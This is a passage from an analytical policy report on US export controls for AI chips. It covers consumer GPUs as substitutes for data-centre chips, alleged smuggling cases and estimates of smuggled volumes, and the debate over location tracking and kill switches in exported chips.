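Raw computing speed is less of an obstacle. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If each RTX 5090 achieved 35 per cent of its training rate, 100,000 of them would finish in about a month. This supports the IAPS claim that a big stockpile could replicate GPT-4, but nobody has shown that so many cards can work together that efficiently. The cards alone would draw 60 megawatts, compared with 15 megawatts for enough H100s to match their training rate, so the site would be expensive to run and hard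 to hide.

### Smaller models and everyday use

Gaming cards are already a practical choice for small models. *Puro-2B* describes training a model with about two billion parameters entirely on RTX 5090s, within a budget of $5,090. Data-centre chips such as the GB200 were unavailable to the team for reasons of policy and cost, and the paper also judges the RTX 5090 a better fit for the job. The cluster reached about 73 per cent of its theoretical peak, by a measure that allows for the different number formats used. The paper names limited memory and the lack of fast links as serious weaknesses, but the model was small enough that neither mattered much.

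Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular task, can be easier still. With LoRA, the developer keeps the model's original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. A model with seven billion parameters needs 14 gigabytes in 16-bit form, which leaves more than half of an RTX 5090's memory free for training.

*ZipServ* (2026) provides the best recent measurement for running models. It timed single layers of two models on an RTX 5090 gaming card and an H800. With standard software, the gaming card took 53 per cent longer on a layer from an 8-billion-parameter model and 126 per cent longer on one from a 24-billion-parameter model. The H800's memory is about 87 per cent faster, which falls between those two figures, as one would expect if reading memory is the bottleneck. Lossless compression of the parameters cut the gaming card's deficits to 14 and 21 per cent.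 Compression might speed up the H800 too, and single layers leave out much of what a real service does, but a gap of this size is small compared with the difference in price.

*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that splitting a model across two gaming cards made it only 1.14 to 1.57 times as fast as on one, with the larger model gaining least. The delay in passing results between the cards is a likelier cause than the paper's explanation, limited memory bandwidth, because two cards have twice the memory bandwidth of one. An operator whose model fits on one card can avoid the problem by running a separate copy on each.

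Jon Peddie, a graphics-industry analyst, told Patrizio that the RTX 5090 was a cheap option for small models if the owner doesn't care about error correction, which catches faults in memory. He didn't think it could serve a large cloud company that has to handle every kind of workload.

### Where the designation still marks a difference

The designation still separates chips that are good for training the largest models from chips that are bad at it. A government concerned only with frontier training loses little, for now, by leaving gaming cards uncontrolled. For fine-tuning, small experiments and running models that fit in 32 gigabytes, the two kinds of chip can do much the same work, and the designation mostly reflects differences in price and support. An army can run a modest open model on a few servers with gaming cards.

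Running very large models is an intermediate case, and memory will probably determine whether consumer cards can do it. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes in 8-bit form. Eight ordinary RTX 5090s hold 256 gigabytes, so the model doesn't fit in one server, but eight cards with 96 gigabytes each would hold 768. A reliable supply of such cards would also help with the part of frontier training in which models generate answers, because separate servers can do that without constantly exchanging data. An independent test of the 96-gigabyte card, with evidence that workshops can make thousands of them, would therefore be a good reason to reconsider Note 2 and the NAC exception.

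A published training run of a 70-billion-parameter model on several thousand gaming cards would be stronger evidence. If it cost about as much as the same run on H100s, the main argument for the designation would no longer hold. A reliable count of converted cards would also help. Nvidia knows how many RTX 5090s it has sold, and surveys of gamers' computers roughly show how many are used for games, so a large unexplained difference would suggest how many have gone to AI. If large numbers of H200s or Huawei chips reached Chinese buyers instead, the price of converted cards should fall well before such a count was complete.

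## What happens to a declared use after resale or diversion

Converted gaming cards are partly a substitute for data-centre chips that Chinese companies can't lawfully import. Other buyers in China get the data-centre chips themselves, often from sellers who were told the chips were going elsewhere. The vendor designated these chips correctly, and in many cases somebody declared who would use them and where. The value of such declarations depends on how often they are false when made and how long the others remain accurate.

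### How a declaration comes to be wrong

Some buyers lie in their original declaration, for example by stating that they will run the servers themselves in Malaysia when they have already arranged to send them to China. The seller could notice that the buyer has no building or power supply to match the order, and a bank could notice that the money comes from China. Employees of the buyer or seller may also know. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) proposes that Congress reward them for reporting it, modelled on an American programme that pays informants on financial fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the penalty.

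A front company makes a false declaration more believable. A shell company with a rented office should fail the usual checks on ownership and capacity, but the front can also be a real cloud provider that buys more chips than it installs in its data centre and sends the rest on. A visitor to the site would find working machines. To notice the surplus, someone would have to compare the company's total purchases from all its suppliers with what is in the racks. A server maker knows only its own sales. Nvidia is better placed to make the comparison because its chips are in all the servers, and so is BIS if it asks for the records.

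An honest buyer may also resell its chips. For example, a cloud company might truthfully declare that it will use them, then sell them two years later because it has gone bankrupt or bought newer ones. Operators that lost their Chinese tenants under the remote-access rule of November 2026 also have reason to sell. The seller knows who is buying, but it probably has no compliance department, and the highest bidder may well be someone who plans to resell the chips in China at black-market prices. The chips' maker might learn of the sale if the new owner asks for repairs or support.

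After a chip has been resold once or twice, its owner may never have seen a declaration and may not know that US rules still apply to the chip. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Selling them within China is not illegal, as Epoch AI notes, so the marketplaces have little reason to remove the listings. But if a seller's photo shows a serial number, the maker can look up who first bought the machine.

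An owner can also remove the GPUs from a server and sell them separately. A typical AI server holds eight, and the empty machine can stay at the declared address with its serial number still attached. An inspector who only counts servers will miss the sale, but one who switches them on and reads each chip's identity will detect it.

Finally, a chip can stay where it is while the operator rents out its computing power. Only the operator deals directly with the tenant, who may be a front. At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December 2026, its chairman, Tim Scott, mentioned reports that Chinese developers were renting computing power from American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Many such rentals broke no promise, because they were mostly lawful until two weeks before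 the hearing.

Checks before a sale can catch a lie or a front company, but they can't catch a later resale, a stripped server or a new tenant, because these happen after the check.

### An illustration with four hand-overs

The following numbers are invented to show how small losses add up. Suppose a batch of chips passes from a server maker to a distributor, then to a reseller, a first user and a second user. That makes four hand-overs. If the chips have a 95 per cent chance of keeping their declared use at each one, the share still used as declared at the end is

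0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81.

If 95 per cent of chips keep their declared use at each hand-over, about 1,900 out of 10,000 are no longer used as declared after four hand-overs, although each company in the chain would find that 95 per cent of what it passed on was in order. The share still used as declared after four hand-overs is 96 per cent if 99 per cent keep their declared use each time, and 66 per cent if 90 per cent do.

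Most companies divert no chips, while a smuggler may divert all the chips it buys. Epoch AI's median estimate puts smuggled computing power at about 3 per cent of the world's total but roughly a third of China's. The average diversion rate across all exports could therefore be low even if the controls were failing for China, the country they were mainly written for. Inspectors will also find more diversion by concentrating on new and fast-growing intermediaries than by checking every company equally.

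### Two criminal cases

Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors say Hsu and the others falsified the shipping papers, and that more than $50 million of the money was wired from China. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips that probably reached China.

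The same investigation led to charges against two other men. According to the complaint against one of them, his associates bought Nvidia GPUs through straw purchasers, who said the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers in American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and the export papers described the goods as generic computer parts. The other man allegedly agreed to have inspectors for a Hong Kong logistics company conceal that the goods were going to China. Both men are presumed innocent.

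If the complaint is right, the false declaration came before any export. A sale inside the United States needs no export licence, so a seller who believed the straw purchaser had little reason to ask for more information. After the relabelling, a customs officer could have identified the chips only by opening the boxes and recognising or testing them.

The larger case began in March 2026 with an indictment of three men connected with the American server maker Supermicro. One was a co-founder and board member, another managed sales in Taiwan, and the third was an outside broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme:

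1. The two Supermicro men had a company in Southeast Asia order the servers, with false papers that named it as the end user.
2. Supermicro shipped the servers to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to the company from there.
3. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.
4. The conspirators filled a rented warehouse with thousands of non-working copies for inspectors to see.

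The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. The copies were displayed during a Supermicro audit that August and again during a Commerce Department inspection. Before the inspection, according to the indictment, surveillance cameras recorded the broker and an associate using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the copies. Supermicro is not a defendant, as its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) notes. The three men are presumed innocent.

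The indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, also alleges that the Southeast Asian company could not have stored or used so many servers. A check of its power supply and floor space should have exposed this, but prosecutors say the people at Supermicro who knew the customer best were running the scheme. That weakens the argument for relying on the seller's knowledge of its buyer, because a seller's compliance staff can be as badly informed as an official if their colleagues are lying to them. An inspector who picked 50 machines at random and switched them on would have discovered the copies.

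The Departments of Commerce and Justice said in a 2026 joint statement that seventeen people had been charged in six investigations under the Trump administration. One reason the number is not higher, according to CNAS, is that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three cases reported in the press, while BIS had about $55 million a year for export enforcement.

### How many chips are smuggled

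Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. When a smuggler sells chips in China, both sides want to hide where they came from, and there is no victim to survey about unreported cases, as there is with burglary. So researchers start with the cases that journalists and prosecutors have discovered, then estimate how many others there are.

CNAS modelled two routes for smuggling AI chips into China in 2024. Shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries, and cloud providers set up as fronts buy large numbers from server makers or chip companies and send part of them on. CNAS ran the calculation many times, each time picking random values from plausible ranges for uncertain inputs such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. The median estimate was around 140,000 smuggled chips, and the results ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.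 At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10 per cent of the training capacity China acquired that year.

As a rough comparison, the stock sellers claimed in online listings implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, and several brokers may have been advertising the same chips.

Epoch AI combined two estimates. One tracked chips leaving the legitimate supply chain. It started with alleged cases totalling 282,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that compares a chip's peak 8-bit speed with that of an H100. Epoch AI lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have arrived, then raised it to account for undiscovered cases.

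Nearly all the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate comes from the detection rate, which is the known cases' share of the total. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro-linked servers went to China, along with between zero and 50,000 of the chips that the Singapore company Megaspeed is suspected of diverting. In a simplified version of the calculation, the midpoints of those ranges and the other cases add up to about 190,000 H100-equivalents, or about 150,000 after a 20 per cent reduction for inaccurate reports. With Epoch AI's median detection rate of 25 per cent, the total is about 600,000. It is 190,000 at a rate of 80 per cent and 1.5 million at 10 per cent. Changing only the detection rate therefore gives results close to Epoch AI's own median of 530,000 and range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

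Epoch AI based that rate partly on detection rates for other crimes, which are about 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. It gives the upper end of its range as 80 per cent in one place and 60 per cent in another. Chip smuggling may be easier to detect than fraud, because a data centre is large and one arrest can reveal years of earlier shipments. But it may be harder, because the chips end up in a country whose authorities do not want to help.

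The other estimate starts with the market inside China. It multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The inputs come mostly from journalists who interviewed sellers and saw contracts. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The table compares Epoch AI's medians, with its 90 per cent ranges in brackets. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, explains the H100-equivalent in the same way.

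| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk, chips | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | – |
| Epoch AI, chips | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |
| Epoch AI, H100-equivalents | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

Tavenner cites a figure of over 450,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025, which is most likely Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000. ChinaTalk's similar total for the two years, 452,000, counts H100-equivalents rather than individual chips. The difference matters because smugglers moved on to Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips in 2025. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds that year, while their total computing power tripled.

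The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took much of its market model from CNAS. All three also depend on a few large cases. The Supermicro indictment and the suspicions about Megaspeed make up almost 90% of Epoch AI's list, and no court has ruled on either.

Researchers disagree about whether the known cases set a minimum. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner that they do. Epoch AI calls its list "neither a ceiling nor a floor" because some allegations may be wrong, but it is almost certain that the true total is above 300,000. This seems slightly inconsistent with its own range, which starts at 290,000 and leaves a 5 per cent chance of a lower figure. Feldgoise compares smuggling to an iceberg and says it matters a lot whether 50 or 90 per cent is hidden. The true total would be twice the known amount in the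 first case and ten times the known amount in the second.

Trade statistics allow a check on estimates of diversion that does not start from known cases. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a September 2026 analysis which found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $31,000 to $34,000 per chip, the range implied by Epoch AI's largest cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips. Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation, since the two countries can record the same goods differently when they travel through a third. But the gap is about the size one would expect if hundreds of thousands of chips reached China by several routes, and it makes the lowest estimates less plausible.

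These figures measure how often a declared location turned out to be false. They exclude cases where only the user differed from the declaration, such as chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Billed to Singapore, shipped elsewhere

A company's own records can mislead too, because a chip may be billed to one address and shipped to another. Nvidia's accounts for fiscal 2025, which Caro quotes, attribute $23.7 billion of revenue, or 18 per cent, to customers billed in Singapore. Shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 per cent of revenue (under about $2.6 billion), so at least $21 billion worth of products billed there went elsewhere.

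Nvidia explained that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoicing, which is common and lawful, so the sales billed there do not measure smuggling. But an official who treated the invoice address as the place of use would have attributed almost a fifth of Nvidia's sales to a country that received very little of the hardware.

A shipping address is not much better. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reminded senators that the company sells chips to computer makers, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia's shipment may therefore end at a factory. The company now reports revenue by where customers have their headquarters, and it warns in its latest annual report that the end customer and the shipping location may be different. A Singapore company could pay for a server there, have it built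 in Taiwan and install it in Malaysia, and all three addresses would be correct.

Caro alleges that Nvidia never needed to know where its chips went. That seems right for Nvidia's financial accounts, which exist to inform investors, but its dealings with Megaspeed show that it could find out more when it chose to.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud company based in Singapore. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia catalogued the machines at Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs. The suspicion that Megaspeed diverted chips on a large scale mostly concerns the other 50,000.

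The missing chips might have been in transit, in storage, at a site Nvidia had not visited, or with a lawful buyer. Epoch AI allows for these innocent explanations by assuming that anywhere from none to 50,000 chips were diverted.

According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on 16 November 2026, Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over what became a criminal investigation. The statement refers to criminal conduct that "may have occurred" but does not include the agents' findings.

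Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia staff inspect some servers that were still in their boxes, The Straits Times reports. Nvidia's general counsel then stopped sales to Megaspeed. Unopened boxes could account for part of the 50,000, but the Supermicro case involved dummy servers, so inspectors should look inside each box before counting it as a server.

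On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List, so anyone sending them American goods needs a licence, which BIS will probably refuse. The rule's stated reason, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), is a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. That is a lower standard than proof that they diverted anything. Singapore is also investigating possible false declarations in server purchases, according to EconoTimes' *Jensen Huang Acknowledges Affair as Senate Examines U.S. Export Controls* (2026). Megaspeed denies the allegations and says it did "lawful business".

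Journalists then found restricted chips in China at companies linked to Alice Huang, who had left Megaspeed in August 2025. The Business Times reported that one data centre had a GB300 rack, among Nvidia's most powerful products (*Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026). Bloomberg traced a rack to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, according to *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026). A few days later the New York Times found nearly 400 servers with restricted chips at companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui (The Straits Times, *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*, 2026). Nvidia replied that it had followed the rules and would track its chips more closely.

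This is good evidence that restricted chips reached China, but weaker evidence about Megaspeed. A link to Megaspeed's former chief executive does not show that the company bought these machines. Nvidia's customers first received GB300 racks around mid-2025, about when Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, so the rack may well have come through another buyer. If each of the 400 servers held eight chips, they account for about 3,200 chips, or 6 per cent of the number missing.

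Jensen Huang's public position changed over the same period. In May 2025, the month in which investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records, he denied that there was any evidence of diversion. According to Caro, he said that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes, so nobody could carry one off in a backpack. But smugglers who order hundreds of systems can ship them by freight. In March 2026, two senators asked the Commerce Secretary to investigate whether Huang's remarks had misled officials who were deciding on Nvidia's licences for China, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026).

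Jensen Huang admitted to the Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that smuggling was taking place, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In a statement to two House committees on 1 December, he had denied, to the best of his knowledge, that Megaspeed diverted any chips to China. In his Senate statement, he instead said "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China", and added that Nvidia is looking into recent reports (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, notes that the later sentence concerns only what Huang believed at the time, so it could remain true even if investigators proved that Megaspeed diverted chips.

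Nvidia's beliefs matter legally because several end-use controls depend on what the seller knew. Huang said in written testimony that he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would divert them. But awareness of a high probability of diversion also counts as knowledge, so sincere trust in a customer is not a complete defence if the warning signs were strong enough. Investigators will want to know when Nvidia's staff first saw the unopened boxes, when they compared Megaspeed's purchases with what was in its racks, and what Nvidia or its server makers delivered afterwards.

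Serial numbers could settle more than further testimony would. Investigators could identify the missing servers by comparing the serial numbers of the machines Megaspeed bought with those of the machines Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites. If one of the missing servers matched a machine in Inner Mongolia or Anhui, that would show that the machine had once belonged to Megaspeed, though not who sent it to China. If most of the missing servers turned up in a Malaysian warehouse with working chips inside, Epoch AI would have to remove more than a third of the computing power on its list of alleged cases.

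## Do tracking and built-in limits cost more trust than they gain?

If Megaspeed's servers had been reporting their location, Nvidia would have had a much earlier sign that thousands of chips were missing. Most opponents of such reporting accept that smuggling happens and that a buyer's promise won't prevent it. They object because they expect the reporting to weaken customers' security and privacy and to reduce American chipmakers' sales.

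### Nvidia's argument about kill switches

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., made the best-known case against built-in controls in the company's August 2025 blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) dates the post to days after a Chinese regulator questioned the company. A back door is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely. Reber argues that neither can be reserved for the right people, because hackers and hostile states will look for it too. Good security, he says, uses several layers of protection so that one failure doesn't compromise the whole system. A kill switch does the opposite, since whoever seizes it controls every chip that has one. If it is part of the hardware, the owner can't remove it after an attack. Reber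 compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

This is a strong argument against remote disabling, but it has little to do with reporting a chip's location. Reber even accepts phone features such as "find my phone" because they are optional software under the user's control. Nvidia nevertheless treated remote disabling and location reporting as one problem because, according to Transformer, either could make foreign customers distrust its products.

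### Critics of location tracking

In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) makes three objections specific to location tracking. First, location would not show whether a GPU in Singapore was serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Second, a tracking system would give attackers something new to fake or break into, and its records would reveal where sensitive computing takes place. Third, honest American firms would have to pay for the system and explain its false alarms, while smugglers continued to operate through shell companies.

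The first objection is correct, but it does not rule out a more modest use of rough location data. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) report that members of an expert working group wanted the data to help officials decide which chips to investigate first.

Hoefer would prefer officials to monitor who acquires chips and how they use them. That would intrude on customers more than location checks do. Tang and Tran explain that if a tenant can split a sensitive job among ten clusters, the monitoring threshold has to be about ten times lower to catch it. Cloud companies might then have to compare payments, identities and patterns of use across accounts, which would mostly affect universities, start-ups and other lawful customers. Some members of the group replied that ordinary research uses so much less computing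 power than frontier training that monitoring could remain narrow under a sensible threshold.

### China's questions about the H20

Nvidia's H20 chip is the best available test of the claim that talk of tracking drives buyers away. The US government stopped sales of the chip to China in April 2025 and agreed in July to allow them again. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20 and submit evidence, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates the regulator's statement, which cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. The statement also cited American AI experts as saying that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature.

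Congress had not passed any such requirement, and Nvidia denied that its chips had a back door that would let anyone access or control them. Nvidia had also been preparing for large sales. DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* cites a Reuters report from that week that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20s from TSMC.

The sales did not come. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter to April 2025, but only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October. In September, Chinese regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX 6000D as well. In November 2026, ten months after BIS opened a route for licensed H200s, Nvidia still assumed no revenue from data-centre computing products in China in its forecast for the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

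Critics of tracking can fairly point out that a mere proposal gave the regulator its stated reason, but China had other reasons to turn away from Nvidia. The April ban had just shown Chinese companies that Washington could suddenly cut off their supply, and *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* links the cool reception to wariness of that control. China also wants to grow its own chip industry. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing allowed some imports only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips, under a "70:30" ratio, and warned companies against buying foreign chips they did not strictly need. In 2023, when there was no tracking proposal to cite, the same regulator found security risks in memory chips from the American company Micron and barred them from critical infrastructure.

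Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's products. They rented them abroad and paid about twice the normal price for smuggled Blackwell systems. Nvidia therefore lost sales much more because of government policy than because buyers feared surveillance. Most likely, the tracking proposals gave Beijing a public argument for a policy it already favoured, and dropping them would not have restored the market.

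Outside China, there is little sign of lost sales so far. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026, 110 per cent more than a year earlier. But Nvidia's own tracking tool was still optional for most customers, and buyers had few alternatives, so these sales don't show that compulsory tracking is harmless. The trust argument will be stronger if Huawei or another Chinese company can one day offer Malaysia or Brazil a comparable chip in large numbers.

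### The reply: software that only reports

Supporters of the Chip Security Act say its critics are attacking a different proposal. *The Chip Security Act*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, argues that a ping-based location check can run as ordinary software, over channels that data centres already use to manage their chips. The owner could see the software, which could not slow or stop the chip even if someone moved it. It would reveal the chip's position only to within about 50 miles. The chip companies would keep the records and notify the government only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

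The group also argues that tracking would help exports. If officials can't tell which Malaysian data centres are honest, they have to restrict the whole country or tolerate smuggling. The country-wide licence requirements of November 2026 support this argument. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with customers in Malaysia, called the new licences "another hurdle" for customers who had already passed background checks. He said his company would promise to use Nvidia's tool if that helped win approval. Rudometkin speaks for one reseller with an obvious interest in getting its orders through, but his comments suggest that some buyers would rather be tracked than refused.

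The direct cost of tracking is also small. Transformer reports that IAPS estimates the firmware update would cost less than $1 million, and that each of the 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost about $25,000 a year. The servers would cost at most $12.5 million a year in total, an amount Nvidia's data-centre business now takes in every 15 minutes.

The Action Fund states in its reply that the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that the bill "may not be construed as requiring" them. Chipmakers could still add them, and Congress could require them later. Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026). Foreign buyers therefore have some reason to worry that reporting is only a first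 step.

The promise that companies will hold the data is also uncertain, because the June version of the bill would let the Commerce Department record each chip's location and end user. Leaving the data with the seller reassures customers but should worry a regulator, because it would make the check less reliable. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) cites New York Times reporting that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, when it had no customers and no experience of running data centres. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, sees the affair as an example of the risk of leaving enforcement to private companies.

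### Nvidia's change of position

Nvidia has since adopted much of what supporters of tracking wanted. In December 2025, it announced the software that became Fleet Intelligence, calling the service optional and stressing that it could not change how a GPU operates. On 6 November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region now had to join the service to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require the tool for all "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States, so that they could verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits. The tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs.

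Fleet Intelligence is still read-only, so Nvidia has not contradicted its statements about kill switches. But Reber defended some software as acceptable because it was optional and under the user's control, and Fleet Intelligence will no longer be optional for foreign neoclouds. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia had not said when the requirement would start, what would happen to companies that refused, or whether BIS would receive data outside its audits. Customers will probably care more about whether BIS receives that data than about the software.

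According to Nvidia's technical description, Fleet Intelligence runs a small program on each server that sends measurements to Nvidia's cloud service. Anyone can inspect the program's source code. The measurements include power use, temperature, faults and how busy the chips are, so a customer who installs the tool to prove where its chips are also sends Nvidia this other information. The Action Fund defends location checks partly on the grounds that companies already collect such data and that power use can reveal a training schedule. This is a good argument for a separate tool that reports only location, but a poor one for Fleet Intelligence, which sends Nvidia the power data too.

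The service also runs attestation checks at least daily, but only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. It can monitor older Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200, but without attestation an auditor would have to trust the operator's software.

### How far the Clipper comparison holds

Nvidia and other critics compare built-in controls with the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government announced in 1993. Clipper scrambled telephone calls with a secret algorithm from the National Security Agency. The government kept a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves to listen to a call. Each chip sent a short block of data so that investigators could identify it. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that a user could forge this block, because its checksum had only 65,536 possible values, and then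 make encrypted calls that the government could not unscramble. Few people bought Clipper devices, and the government gave up on the scheme.

The Action Fund says that location software, unlike the Clipper chip, needs no new hardware, cannot read any data, and would operate openly under companies' control. The inability to read data is the most important difference, because Clipper existed to give the government access to private conversations. The government also had to store a secret key for every Clipper chip, and anyone who stole both halves of a key could have read that chip's calls. A verifier checking a chip's location needs only its public key, which cannot be used to read the chip's data or control it.

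Even so, the comparison with Clipper holds in two respects. Blaze's discovery meant that a determined suspect could evade Clipper while ordinary users remained exposed to it, and a location check could fail in the same way if smugglers learned to extract chips' signing keys. Clipper also failed commercially because buyers, especially foreign ones, had no reason to choose a product with built-in access for the US government. Location tracking gives away much less, but foreign customers may not care about the difference. Tracking is worse in one respect, because the Chip Security Act would be compulsory for exporters, while Clipper was officially voluntary.

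### What each design exposes

The designs differ in what an outsider learns and in whether the outsider can stop the chip:

| Design | What an outsider learns | Power over the chip | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location reporting | Identity and rough position | None | Find chips or fake their position |
| Fleet monitoring | Also power use, activity and faults | None | Also guess what kind of work customers run |
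| Expiring licences | Which chips need renewal | Can let a chip stop | Block renewals, or license diverted chips |
| Remote disabling | Which chips are connected | Can stop a chip at once | Stop many chips at once |

**Read-only reporting** is open to Hoefer's objections but to few of Reber's. An independent security audit would show how much the reporting adds to the risk of attack. The audit should cover both the program on the server and Nvidia's cloud service, which holds all customers' records. It should also compare any flaws with those in Nvidia's ordinary driver, which every GPU server already runs and which has far more control over the machine. A pilot could test whether location data is useful enough without context. If officials investigated every alert from 50 data centres for a year, and also inspected sites at random, they could see whether the alerts led them to more missing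 chips than the random inspections did.

An expiring licence is in effect a kill switch with a delay, though the delay reduces the danger from hackers and breakdowns. If a licence lasts 90 days and the owner renews it with 30 days left, an attack that blocks renewals for a week won't shut down any chips. But the regulator's signing key becomes the kind of single point of failure Reber warns about, because a thief could use it to license smuggled chips. A pilot should count how many honest owners lost computing time through late or mistaken refusals, and an outside team should try to steal the key and forge licences. Neither test would reassure a government that fears the regulator will deliberately refuse renewals during a trade dispute.

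Nvidia's case is strongest against **remote disabling**. An audit could find flaws in the mechanism, but it could not show that nobody would find another one later, or that a future American government would use the power sparingly. Remote disabling also gives a regulator little that location reports and expiring licences don't already provide.

The new requirement for neoclouds should produce the first useful sales data on whether tracking drives customers away. In Southeast Asia, the requirement coincides with the new licence rules, so either could cause a fall in orders. Europe and Japan would be a better test, because neoclouds there must use the tool but don't face the country-wide licence requirement. If they began to buy fewer chips from Nvidia and more from AMD or Chinese suppliers, while other companies in the same countries kept buying from Nvidia as before, tracking would be the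 likely reason.
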